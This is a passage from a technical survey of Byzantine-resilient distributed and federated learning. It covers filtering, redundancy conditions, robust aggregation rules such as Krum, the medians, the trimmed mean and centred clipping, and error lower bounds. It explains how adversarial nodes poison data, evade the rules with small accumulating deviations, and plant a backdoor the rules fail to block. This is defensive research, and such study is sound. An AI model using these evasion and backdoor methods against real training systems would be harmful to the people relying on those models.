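Another of Sundaram and Gharesifard's examples shows what one adversarial node can do while staying within the range of the honest nodes' values. Five nodes are fully connected. Three have the loss $x^2$, the fourth has $(x-9)^2$ and the fifth is adversarial. The combined loss of the four honest nodes is lowest at $x=2.25$. Each honest node starts at its own optimum, 0 for the first three and 9 for the fourth, and uses the filter with $f=1$.

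The liar first sends the same value as the three nodes at 0. Each of those three discards the fourth node's value as the highest it has received, so the fourth node has no influence on them. The fourth node still averages with them, and all four honest nodes approach 0. When they are close together, the liar switches to a value above the fourth node's, so the three nodes discard the liar's value and keep the fourth node's. With equal weights, the fourth node's loss gets a weight of 3/11, and the honest nodes drift towards $27/11$, or about 2.45. When the liar switches back, they return towards 0. The liar can repeat this cycle forever, although each swing takes more rounds than the last because the steps keep shrinking.

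At every stage the honest nodes stay close together and within the range of their optima, so the guarantee holds, yet they never settle on a model. Part II of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015) gives a formula that helps to explain this. If the nodes stopped computing gradients after some round, they would agree on

$$\pi(0)\cdot x(0)-\sum_r \alpha_{r-1}\,\pi(r)\cdot d(r-1),$$

where $x(0)$ lists their starting values, $d(r-1)$ lists their gradients in a given round, and each $\pi(r)$ is a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the weights were the same in every round, the nodes would minimise one fixed weighted loss. The liar in the example changes them whenever it switches.

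As in plain consensus, the filter also worsens the result when nobody attacks. If the fifth node is honest and its loss really is $x^2$, the optimum is 1.8, but the other nodes with that loss still discard the fourth node's value, and all five end at 0.

### Redundant losses

An algorithm can find the exact optimum for the honest nodes if and only if the nodes' losses satisfy a condition called $2f$-redundancy. As *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) states it, any group of $n-f$ nodes must have the same set of optima as every subgroup of at least $n-2f$ of its members. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) credits the condition to Gupta and Vaidya, who published it in 2020.

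The condition is necessary for much the same reason as before. Suppose a group of $n-f$ nodes has its optimum at 3, but $n-2f$ of its members have theirs at 2. Let the $f$ nodes outside the group act as if their optimum were also 2. The right answer is 3 if these outside nodes are adversarial, but 2 if the adversarial nodes are instead the $f$ group members outside the smaller group. The messages are the same in both cases, so an algorithm cannot distinguish them.

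To see why redundancy is sufficient, suppose the nodes have broadcast their losses, so all hold the same list. They look for a group of $n-f$ nodes in which every subgroup of $n-2f$ has the same optimum as the whole group. At least one exists, because there are at least $n-f$ honest nodes. Any such group contains at least $n-2f$ honest nodes, and by redundancy their optimum is the honest optimum. But the search is slow. With 20 nodes and $f=3$, there are 1,140 groups with 680 subgroups each.

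A simple case that meets the condition has five exact sensors, one of which may report a false value. The unknown position is $(x,y)=(2,3)$, and the sensors measure $x$, $y$, $x+y$, $x-y$ and $x+2y$. Each sensor's loss is the squared difference between its reading and the reading that a proposed position would give. Any two correct readings determine the position, so any three do as well. If the last sensor reports 20 instead of 8, every group of four that includes it fails the test, and the other four give $(2,3)$.

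Noise makes different groups of sensors give slightly different positions, which violates the exact condition. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* therefore allows an error of up to $\epsilon$ in the answer. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, a version of redundancy that allows small differences between the groups' optima is necessary and sufficient for an approximate answer.

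For smooth convex losses, $2f$-redundancy requires all honest losses to share an optimum, because if adding a node to a group never moves the optimum, that node's own gradient there must be zero. If each loss has only one optimum, as with smooth losses that penalise large weights, every node could find the answer alone. Redundancy is useful when a single node's data do not determine the answer, as with the sensors.

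The problem then becomes finding a point in every honest node's set of optima. *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (2024) uses this connection to study networks that are not fully connected. An earlier peer-to-peer method, in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020), avoids searching through groups but also needs a positive "fault-tolerance margin" to find the exact optimum.

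### Learning from data of the same kind

Machine learning needs a model with a low expected loss on new examples, which doesn't have to be the exact optimum for the training examples. If all honest nodes draw their examples from the same source, their losses become more alike as the nodes collect more data. Minimizing any weighted average of those losses then gives nearly the same model, so an adversarial node that can only change the weights does little damage.

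*ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) measures the remaining damage by an effective number of examples. If each node has $N$ examples and the honest nodes' losses have weights $\alpha_j$, the effective number is $N/\sum_j\alpha_j^2$, calculated for the least even weights that occur during training. The excess expected loss shrinks roughly as one over the square root of this number. With ten honest nodes and 1,000 examples each, equal weights give 10,000 effective examples. If one node has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the number falls to 3,600. If one node has all the weight, it falls to 1,000, the same as for a node that trains alone.

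A node that trains alone is also immune to false messages. On this measure, cooperation among ten honest nodes can reduce excess loss by a factor of at most about 3.2. Yang and Bajwa state that the weights are equal exactly when there are no Byzantine nodes, but their averaging rule does not ensure this. The three honest nodes in the line above follow the same rule without filtering, and their weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, although the loss of effective examples is small.

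The range guarantee does not carry over from single numbers to vectors, which is a separate difficulty for models with many parameters. Suppose two honest nodes have the losses $100x^2+y^2$ and $(x-1)^2+100(y-1)^2$. Their own optima are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but the optimum of the sum is about $(0.01,\,0.99)$. This point is far from the line segment between the local optima, so a method that kept the result in their convex hull would exclude it.

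### ByRDiE and BRIDGE

Yang and Bajwa's first method for this setting, RD-SVM (2016), trained a support vector machine among peers that included Byzantine nodes. As they acknowledged in 2017, it came without theoretical guarantees and did not extend to other learning problems. ByRDiE, short for Byzantine-resilient distributed coordinate descent, addressed both shortcomings by training one parameter at a time, so that each step is a problem with a single number. For parameter $k$, a node does the following:

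1. It sends its current value of the parameter to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values it has received. Unlike W-MSR, it does so wherever its own value lies.
3. It takes the plain average of the remaining values and its own.
4. It subtracts the step size times entry $k$ of its own gradient.

The nodes repeat this $T$ times, then move on to the next parameter, and start again after the last one.

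If all Byzantine nodes are removed, along with any choice of up to $f$ incoming links to each honest node, the graph must still contain at least $f+1$ nodes from each of which information can reach every other honest node. Four fully connected nodes meet this condition for $f=1$. After the removals, each of the three honest nodes still receives information from at least one other, so at least two of them form a loop that can reach the third. Yang and Bajwa describe how to check this condition efficiently as an open problem. In random graphs, they found that it often holds when every node has more than $2f$ neighbours.

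For smooth convex losses with a strictly convex penalty on the parameters, the honest nodes provably reach consensus, and with enough data their expected loss comes close to the best possible. The proof covers the squared hinge loss but not the original hinge loss, which has a kink.

The rate of one over a square root treats the number of parameters $P$ as fixed. In the theorem for large $T$, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly as $P^3$ if the other constants stay the same. For a linear classifier on Spambase, with 58 parameters, $P^3$ is about 195,000. Such bounds are often pessimistic, but this one guarantees little for models with many parameters.

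ByRDiE is also slow because each gradient entry depends on the parameters the nodes have just changed. Yang and colleagues point out that the nodes therefore cannot update the parameters in parallel, which adds to both coordination and local computation. One pass over a million parameters takes at least a million rounds of messages. At 10 milliseconds per round, the communication alone would take almost three hours.

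Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, removed this bottleneck. In Byzantine-resilient decentralized gradient descent, each node sends its whole parameter vector in every round. The recipient filters each entry separately, averages what remains and subtracts a step along its full gradient:

$$[w_j]_k\leftarrow\frac{1}{n_j-2f+1}\Bigl([w_j]_k+\sum_{i\ \text{kept for}\ k}[w_i]_k\Bigr)-\alpha_t\,[\nabla h_j(w_j)]_k,$$

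where $n_j$ is the number of neighbours of node $j$. A node may keep a neighbour's third weight and discard its fourth.

| | ByRDiE | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each message | 1 | $P$ |
| Rounds to update every parameter once | At least $P$ | 1 |
| Losses covered by the proof | Smooth and convex, with a strictly convex penalty | Smooth and strongly convex |
| Graph condition | At least $f+1$ nodes can still reach all honest nodes | The same |
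| Guarantee | Consensus, and the lowest expected loss as local data grow | The same |

With $T=1$, both methods send $P$ numbers over each link to update every parameter once, so BRIDGE needs fewer rounds but sends the same amount of data. It also calculates the gradient once per round instead of once per parameter. Its proof assumes that the loss is bounded and strongly convex, which is possible only if the parameters stay within a bounded region. Yang and Bajwa also tested both methods on non-convex problems, which the proofs do not cover.

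Filtering each entry separately can produce a vector outside the convex hull of the honest nodes' vectors, as in the earlier example with seven nodes. When the honest nodes have plenty of data from the same source, their local optima lie close together and the possible error is small. If hospitals have different patients, more data from each will not remove the difference, and neither proof applies.

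The uneven weights are then a lasting source of bias. Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, avoid them by limiting how far a message can differ from the recipient's own value instead of discarding it. Suppose two honest nodes at 0 and 10 give each other's values a weight of one half, and each treats the other as at most 2 away. They move to 1 and 9, and their average is still 5. The two changes cancel because both nodes use the same weight and limit. Nothing cancels the effect of a dishonest node's messages, so the method also uses links to suspicious neighbours less often. In tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the version designed for cases where dishonest nodes are imperfectly isolated was up to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than filtering each entry.

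### Arbitrary messages and poisoned data

RD-SVM and Zhang and Zhu's game-based support vector machine both train linear classifiers among peers. RD-SVM assumes that a Byzantine node can send anything, whereas the game covers only poisoned data. Using smaller weights, as Zhang and Zhu recommend, does nothing to stop a node that sends the same false parameters in every round.

Since the Byzantine model includes poisoned data, ByRDiE and BRIDGE keep their guarantees if an attacker changes all the data at up to $f$ nodes by any amount. These guarantees require a limit on the number of corrupted nodes, so unlike the game, they don't cover an attacker who makes small changes to the data at every node. No node is then honest in the sense that the proofs require, and the values left after filtering out the extremes are just as corrupt.

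## Robust averaging of gradients at a server, 2017 to 2021

ByRDiE and BRIDGE must keep the honest nodes in agreement while they learn. A trusted server removes this requirement. Nodes send their gradients only to the server, so a Byzantine node cannot send different values to different nodes, and the server sends all nodes the same model at the start of each round. The server must still estimate the average of the honest gradients from $n$ vectors, up to $f$ of which are false.

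In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) study this problem for stochastic gradient descent, in which each node calculates its gradient from a small random sample of examples, called a mini-batch. Gradients from honest nodes therefore scatter around the true gradient, even when all nodes draw from the same source. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server never fails. If it could fail, several machines could each run a copy of it, but the copies would have to agree with one another.

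A single bad node can steer a weighted average as easily as a plain one. Suppose the server calculates $\sum_i\lambda_i V_i$ from the vectors $V_i$, with no weight equal to zero. If node $n$ is Byzantine and knows the other vectors, it can produce any result $U$ by sending

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Bigl(U-\sum_{i<n}\lambda_iV_i\Bigr).$$

If the server gives an adversarial node a smaller weight in the average, the node can send a larger vector to have the same effect. A weight of zero would stop it, but the server would need to know which node is adversarial.

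### Four rules applied to five gradients

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a calculation that limits the influence of a minority of inputs. Suppose four honest nodes send $(1,4)$, $(2,2)$, $(4,3)$ and $(5,3)$, whose average is $(3,3)$, and a Byzantine node sends $(-37,-37)$. With $f=1$, the main rules give these results:

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages all five vectors | $(-5,-5)$ |
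| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the median of each entry separately | $(2,3)$ |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each entry and averages the rest | $(2.33,\,2.67)$ |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all five vectors | About $(2.2,\,2.2)$ |
| Krum | Selects the vector closest to its nearest $n-f-2$ others | $(4,3)$ |

The plain average points opposite to the honest gradients, so a gradient descent step using it would raise the loss. The other four results lie within 1.2 of the honest average. The trimmed mean is almost the same filter as in BRIDGE, except that the server has no value of its own to keep.

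Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, gives each vector the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j}\|V_i-V_j\|^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the $n-f-2$ vectors nearest to $V_i$, and selects the vector with the lowest score. In the example, each vector has two such neighbours. The honest vectors score 15, 10, 6 and 11, and the false one scores over 6,000.

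Krum's score must count only a vector's near neighbours. If it covered all the other vectors, two bad nodes could cooperate. One could move the overall average far away, and the other could send a vector close to that average and be selected. The server could instead look for the most compact group of $n-f$ vectors, but with 100 nodes and $f=20$ it would have to check about $5\times10^{20}$ groups, whereas Krum needs only the distances between pairs of vectors.

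Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient Krum selects points, on average, in roughly the right direction if $n\ge 2f+3$ and the true gradient is long enough compared with the noise. With 25 nodes and $f=5$, the true gradient must be more than 11 times as long as the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one. Using 100 times as many examples per mini-batch cuts the noise to a tenth. But the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails unless the noise shrinks too.

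Krum also discards most of the vectors the honest nodes send. A variant called Multi-Krum averages the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores. In the example, $m=4$ gives exactly $(3,3)$.

Distances between long vectors can hide a large error in one entry. Suppose a model has a million parameters and each entry of an honest gradient has a standard deviation of 1. Two honest gradients are then about 1,414 apart, and an error of 50 in one entry raises this only to about 1,415. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed Bulyan in 2018 to address this weakness, as *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) explains. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ vectors and then trims each entry separately. It needs at least $4f+3$ nodes to tolerate $f$ bad ones, or seven to tolerate one. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) raises a related objection to Krum. If faults can affect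 different entries at different nodes, every vector may contain a false entry, and a rule that returns one vector unchanged will then return a false entry too.

The geometric median has no simple formula, so the server has to approximate it. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) proposes dividing the nodes into groups, averaging the gradients within each group and taking the geometric median of those averages. Averaging within groups reduces the noise, but one bad node can corrupt its group's average.

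### How the error depends on data and bad nodes

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how close a model trained with such rules comes to the best possible one. Let each of $n$ nodes hold $N$ examples from the same source, and let $\delta$ be the share of nodes that are Byzantine. If the expected loss is strongly convex and the server uses a trimmed mean, the distance between the learned and the best parameters is at most of the order of

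$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms.

The second term is the ordinary sampling error for $nN$ examples. The first comes from the Byzantine nodes. An honest node's gradient has noise of about $1/\sqrt N$, so a false value that far from the true one can pass as honest. If a share $\delta$ of the values are false in this way, they shift the average by about $\delta/\sqrt N$.

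Suppose there are 100 nodes with 10,000 examples each, and ten of the nodes are Byzantine. The sampling error and the Byzantine term are then both 0.001. With 10,000 nodes, 1,000 of them Byzantine, the sampling error falls to 0.0001 but the Byzantine term stays at 0.001. If the share of Byzantine nodes stays the same, adding nodes therefore stops helping at some point, while adding data at each node always helps. Cooperation still helps in both cases, because a node that trained alone would have an error of about 0.01.

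Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $n$, $N$ and $\delta$, however much the nodes communicate. The coordinate-wise median has an additional error of order $1/N$, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. This error matters mainly when each node has fewer examples than there are nodes. But the median needs weaker assumptions about extreme gradients than the trimmed mean does, and no estimate of how many nodes are bad. The trimmed mean needs an upper bound on $\delta$, and an unnecessarily high bound makes it less accurate.

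The simplified formulas leave out the number of parameters, $d$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that if we assume only that the gradients have bounded covariance, the Byzantine error of the median and the trimmed mean can grow as $\sqrt{\delta d}$. The best achievable rate is $\sqrt\delta$, which is 1,000 times smaller for a model with a million parameters.

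In their experiments, Yin and colleagues reversed the labels of MNIST digits at the Byzantine nodes, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. Those nodes then followed the algorithm. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Nodes (bad) | Average, no attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional neural network | 10 (1) | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

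Both rules recovered most of the loss, but on the neural network the median was still 6.9 points below training without an attack. The comparison does not include either rule without an attack, so it is unclear how much of that gap comes from the median itself.

Yin and colleagues also tested a method that needs only one round of communication. Every node trains its own model to completion and sends the parameters to the server, which takes their coordinate-wise median. With one of ten nodes training on random labels, the median gave 89.0% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for the plain average. Without an attack, the plain average gave 91.8%.

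### Small deviations that add up

Baruch and colleagues studied nodes that, unlike those with reversed labels, try to evade the server's rule. They found that such nodes can cause serious damage while sending vectors close to the honest ones. If these vectors deviate by no more than the ordinary spread of honest gradients, a rule that removes outliers does not exclude them.

One such deviation does little harm, but deviations that always point the same way accumulate over many rounds. Errors from honest nodes largely cancel because their direction varies from round to round. Over 10,000 rounds, independent random errors of size 1 add up to about 100, while a constant error of 0.1 adds up to 1,000.

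This is consistent with the bounds of Yin and colleagues, which allow the server's estimate to be off by about $\delta/\sqrt N$ in every round. Their analysis uses all of a node's data for each gradient. With mini-batches, the batch size takes the place of $N$ in a single round, so the permitted error is much larger.

Baruch and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with about a fifth of the nodes corrupted. Without an attack it reached 59.6% accuracy. They report drops of 28% to 66%, which must be relative, since accuracy cannot fall by 66 points from 59.6%. On that reading, the results were:

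| Rule | Reported drop | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | About 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | About 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | About 29% |
| Krum | 66% | About 20% |

The trimmed mean was a variant that keeps the values nearest the median. The plain average did best because the honest four-fifths of the nodes diluted the deviation. Krum did worst because it relies on a single vector. Each honest vector has noise in every entry, so a false vector near the average can look more typical than any honest one. A single large false vector still defeats plain averaging, so this result does not justify using it.

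In other tests, the corrupted nodes planted a backdoor that made the model misclassify images containing a certain pattern but otherwise barely affected it. On MNIST, the robust rules failed to block the backdoor in nearly every case, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

### Failures without an attacker

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that several of these rules can fail even if every node is honest. Suppose each gradient is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the true average is 0. For any odd number of nodes, however large, the coordinate-wise median and Krum return $+1$ or $-1$.

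They found a similar problem in a version of MNIST where each class was half as common as the one before. Sixteen nodes each used one image per gradient, and there was no attack. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum reached at most about 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes. The gradients for the other classes were rare and different, so the rules ignored them and the model never learned those classes.

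The trimmed mean had no such ceiling. However, under the paper's default settings, the share trimmed equals the share of bad nodes. If Karimireddy and colleagues used those settings in this test, which had no bad nodes, the rule trimmed nothing and was identical to the plain average.

### Why one round is not enough

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that no rule can reach the exact optimum in every case if it looks only at the current round. An example with 100 nodes, up to 20 of them bad, shows the difficulty:

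- All nodes are honest. In each round, each gradient is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the true average is 1.
- Eighty nodes are honest and always send 0, so the true average is 0. The other twenty are bad and send as many 10s between them as honest nodes would have sent in the first case.

The server receives about ten 10s and ninety 0s per round in both cases. If it does not track which node sent each value, it cannot tell the cases apart and must give the wrong answer in at least one. Over 1,000 rounds, however, the nodes' averages differ between the cases. In the first, every node averages close to 1. In the second, eighty nodes average 0 and, if the bad nodes send 10 equally often, the other twenty average about 5.

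The theorem gives a minimum error of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum. Running more rounds does not reduce this error. The theorem applies to Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median. Keeping records helps only if the bad nodes stay the same, since an attacker who controlled a different set of nodes in every round would leave no consistent pattern. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance to prevent nodes from changing identity.

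### Momentum at the nodes

A simple way to use the past is momentum. Each honest node $i$ keeps a running average $m_i$ of its gradients $g_i$ and sends that to the server instead of the latest gradient:

$$m_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,g_i+\beta\,m_i .$$

The server then applies a robust rule to the $m_i$. With $\beta=0.9$, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients, and with $\beta=0.99$ roughly the last hundred. If the true gradient changes slowly, the spread of the honest vectors falls to about 23% of its original size in the first case and about 7% in the second. A constant deviation does not shrink, so one that equaled the original spread is now more than 4 times the honest spread in the first case and more than 14 times in the second, and it stands out. A bad node can respond by making its deviation smaller, but this also reduces the harm it does.

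The nodes have to do this averaging themselves. Many ordinary training methods apply momentum at the server after combining the gradients, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) distinguishes this from momentum applied at the nodes. Momentum at the server cannot expose the deviation because it is already part of the combined gradient.

Karimireddy and colleagues credit independent work by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault with observing the benefit in experiments, and add a proof. For a suitable robust rule, the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over $T$ rounds, is at most of the order of

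$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Bigl(\frac1n+\delta\Bigr)} .$$

This tends to zero as training goes on, even for non-convex losses, although a zero gradient does not guarantee the lowest loss. With 25 honest nodes, the term in brackets is 0.04. If five of the 25 are bad, it is 0.24, so reaching the same bound takes about six times as many rounds, ignoring constants.

The lower bound of Yin and colleagues still holds because it applies to a fixed amount of data. The momentum proof assumes fresh, independent noise in every round, so the amount of data grows with $T$. Momentum also does not remove lasting differences between nodes' data.

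### Centred clipping

The proof needs a rule whose error shrinks to zero as the share of bad nodes does, which the median and Krum do not provide. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore proposed centred clipping. The server starts from a reference vector $v$, normally the previous round's result, and limits how far each node can pull it:

$$v\leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_i(m_i-v)\,\min\Bigl(1,\frac{\tau}{\|m_i-v\|}\Bigr).$$

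If a node's vector is within a distance $\tau$ of $v$, the server uses it unchanged. If it is farther away, the server shortens its difference from $v$ to length $\tau$ but keeps the direction. No node can therefore move the result by more than $\tau/n$ in one step.

In the example with five gradients, let $v=(2,2)$ and $\tau=4$. All four honest gradients are within 4 of $v$, so their differences from $v$ count in full. The false vector is about 55 away, so the server shortens its difference to length 4. The result is about $(2.23,\,2.23)$, and repeating the step leads to about $(2.29,\,2.29)$. The false vector still pulls the result away from $(3,3)$, but its effect would be the same if it were a million times as far away in the same direction.

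With 1,000 nodes, one step of the calculation requires 1,000 distances, whereas Krum requires almost 500,000, one for each pair of nodes. However, the guarantee holds only when at most 10% of nodes are bad, and it contains a constant of 4,000 that Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to improve.

*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) shows that the choice of $\tau$ also matters. If all honest nodes send 0 and the bad ones send $\tau/2$, the server clips nothing and repeated steps lead to the plain average. With a fifth of the nodes bad and $\tau=10$, the result is 1, while the median would return the correct value, 0. To avoid this error, $\tau$ has to shrink as the honest nodes' values get closer together, but the server does not know how spread out those values are.

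Karimireddy and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with 25 nodes and four attacks, including one by Baruch and colleagues. Momentum generally improved every rule. Centred clipping had the best accuracy in almost all tests, and with momentum it nearly matched attack-free training against the two attacks that build up over time. In tests without momentum, varying $\tau$ from 0.1 to 1,000 made little difference.

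The paper by Karimireddy and colleagues is inconsistent about the number of bad nodes. The main text gives five for most attacks and eleven for one, but the appendix gives eleven for all of them. Both numbers exceed the 10% that the guarantee covers, so the good results are only experimental evidence. They also ran each setting only twice.

### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these rules, mostly as baselines for newer methods. *ByzFL* (2025) is an open-source Python library for testing robust rules against attacks under the same conditions. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of training among hospitals, describes the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and centred clipping. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) describes Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median as widely used and compares its method with them.

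One way to compare the rules is by a robustness coefficient, $\lambda$. The squared distance between a rule's result and the honest average must never exceed $\lambda$ times the honest vectors' average squared distance from that average. A smaller $\lambda$ is better. The formulas in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* give these values for 25 nodes:

| Rule | One bad node | Five bad nodes |
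|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.3 | 8 |
| Geometric median | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The trimmed mean has by far the best guarantee, especially with one bad node, because it still averages most of the values. These guarantees are upper bounds, so a rule may do better in practice. Practitioners often preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but Multi-Krum had no such guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum and are better in realistic cases.

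A server with few participants has little choice of robust averaging rule. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) trains with four participants. With four values, the median and the trimmed mean that drops one value at each end both equal the average of the middle two. The server can still calculate Krum with $f=1$, but Krum's guarantee requires at least five nodes.

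Later methods still use momentum at the nodes. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) averages each node's gradients twice and compresses the messages, and *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) adapts the approach to Muon, a newer training algorithm. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026), the training method mattered more than the aggregation rule. When bad nodes flipped bits on MNIST, accuracy across the geometric median, Krum and coordinate-wise median was 76.5% to 78.8% with the basic method and 86.0% to 86.1% with normalised momentum steps.

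Krum and the trimmed mean are difficult to adapt to a network without a server, as *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) explains. Both rules need the full list of vectors, and a Byzantine node can give different peers different lists. Even a slight difference between two lists can make Krum select very different vectors. Clipping is easier to adapt, as in the peer-to-peer method of Dezhboro and colleagues.

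## What resilience costs in accuracy, 2020 to 2026

A robust rule can reduce accuracy in three ways. When every node is honest, it may discard useful messages. Under attack, some error remains that no rule could remove. And if the attacker can only alter data, a rule that guards against arbitrary messages may do more harm than the attack. All three losses grow as the honest nodes' data differ more.

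### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) reports the accuracy lost by robust rules when twenty honest nodes trained a classifier on a version of MNIST in which each digit was rarer than the one before. When every node had a similar mix of digits, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and the worst robust rule, the coordinate-wise median, reached 97.7%. When the nodes held different digits, plain averaging still reached 98.8%, and centred clipping was the only robust rule that lost no accuracy. Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%.

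Krum and the two medians ignored the rarer digits, as they had in the earlier test with one image per gradient. Larger mini-batches would not help here, because a node that holds only threes sends a gradient based only on threes, however many images it uses.

### An honest minority looks like a group of liars

Some error remains under attack because the server cannot always tell a liar from an honest node with unusual data.

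Suppose there are ten nodes, up to two of which may be adversarial. Eight report the loss $\tfrac12w^2$ and two report $\tfrac12(w-5)^2$. If all ten are honest, the best $w$ is 1. If the two are adversarial, the best $w$ for the other eight is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is at least 0.5 from one of the two optima.

The same example gives a general formula. Let a share $\delta$ of the nodes have the loss $\tfrac12(w-c)^2$ and the rest $\tfrac12w^2$. If all are honest, the average squared distance between a node's gradient and the overall gradient is $\zeta^2=\delta(1-\delta)c^2$. The two possible optima are $\delta c$ apart, so in one of the two cases the squared gradient at the server's answer is at least

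$$\Bigl(\frac{\delta c}{2}\Bigr)^2=\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\delta=0.2$ and $c=5$, $\zeta^2$ is 4 and the bound is 0.25. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm has an error of at least this order, $\delta\zeta^2$. Doubling the share of bad nodes doubles $\delta\zeta^2$, and doubling the differences between honest gradients quadruples it.

More training rounds do not reduce this error, and neither do more examples if the nodes draw data from different sources. In Yin and colleagues' bound, the Byzantine term shrinks as each node collects more data, but only because all the honest nodes draw from the same source.

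The adversarial nodes in this example follow the algorithm exactly but use false data, so the lower bound applies to data poisoning as well as to false messages.

### A breakdown point below one half

The quantity $\zeta$ has to cover the differences between honest gradients for every possible $w$, and in some simple problems no finite $\zeta$ does. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example from least-squares regression. One node's gradient is $w$ and the other's is always 0, so the average squared difference from the overall gradient is $w^2/4$, which has no upper limit. They therefore let the differences grow with the overall gradient $g$:

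$$\text{average of }\|g_i-g\|^2\ \le\ G^2+B^2\|g\|^2 .$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of honest node $i$. $G$ limits the disagreement that remains at the optimum, where $g=0$, and $B$ describes how fast the disagreement grows away from the optimum. In the two-node example, $g=w/2$, so $G=0$ and $B=1$.

With this measure, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error if

$$\frac fn\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

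For $B=0$ this is the familiar limit of one half. The limit is lower for larger $B$ because some parameters may depend on the data of only a few honest nodes. Suppose a spam filter has a weight $w$ for a word that occurs in the e-mails of only two of the ten honest nodes. Each of these two nodes has the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and the other eight have a gradient of zero for this weight. The overall gradient is $(w-1)/5$, and the average squared difference between the nodes' gradients and the overall gradient is $0.16(w-1)^2$, which is four times the square of the overall gradient. So $G=0$, $B^2=4$ and the breakdown point is one sixth.

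If two of the twelve nodes (one sixth) are adversarial, they can behave as if their loss were $\tfrac12(w-100)^2$. The server then has two nodes that favor $w=1$, two that favor $w=100$ and eight that provide no information, so it cannot tell which pair is honest. The two honest nodes that favor $w=1$ would outnumber a single adversarial node. The honest losses are thus $2f$-redundant for one adversarial node but not for two.

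Below the breakdown point, if the overall honest loss is smooth and strongly convex, the excess loss that an algorithm can guarantee is at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2,$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly the overall loss curves. With 100 nodes, the middle factor takes these values:

| Bad nodes | $B^2=0$ | $B^2=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
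| 20 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 6 |

With $B^2=2$, the breakdown point is 25 bad nodes, and the error rises steeply just before it.

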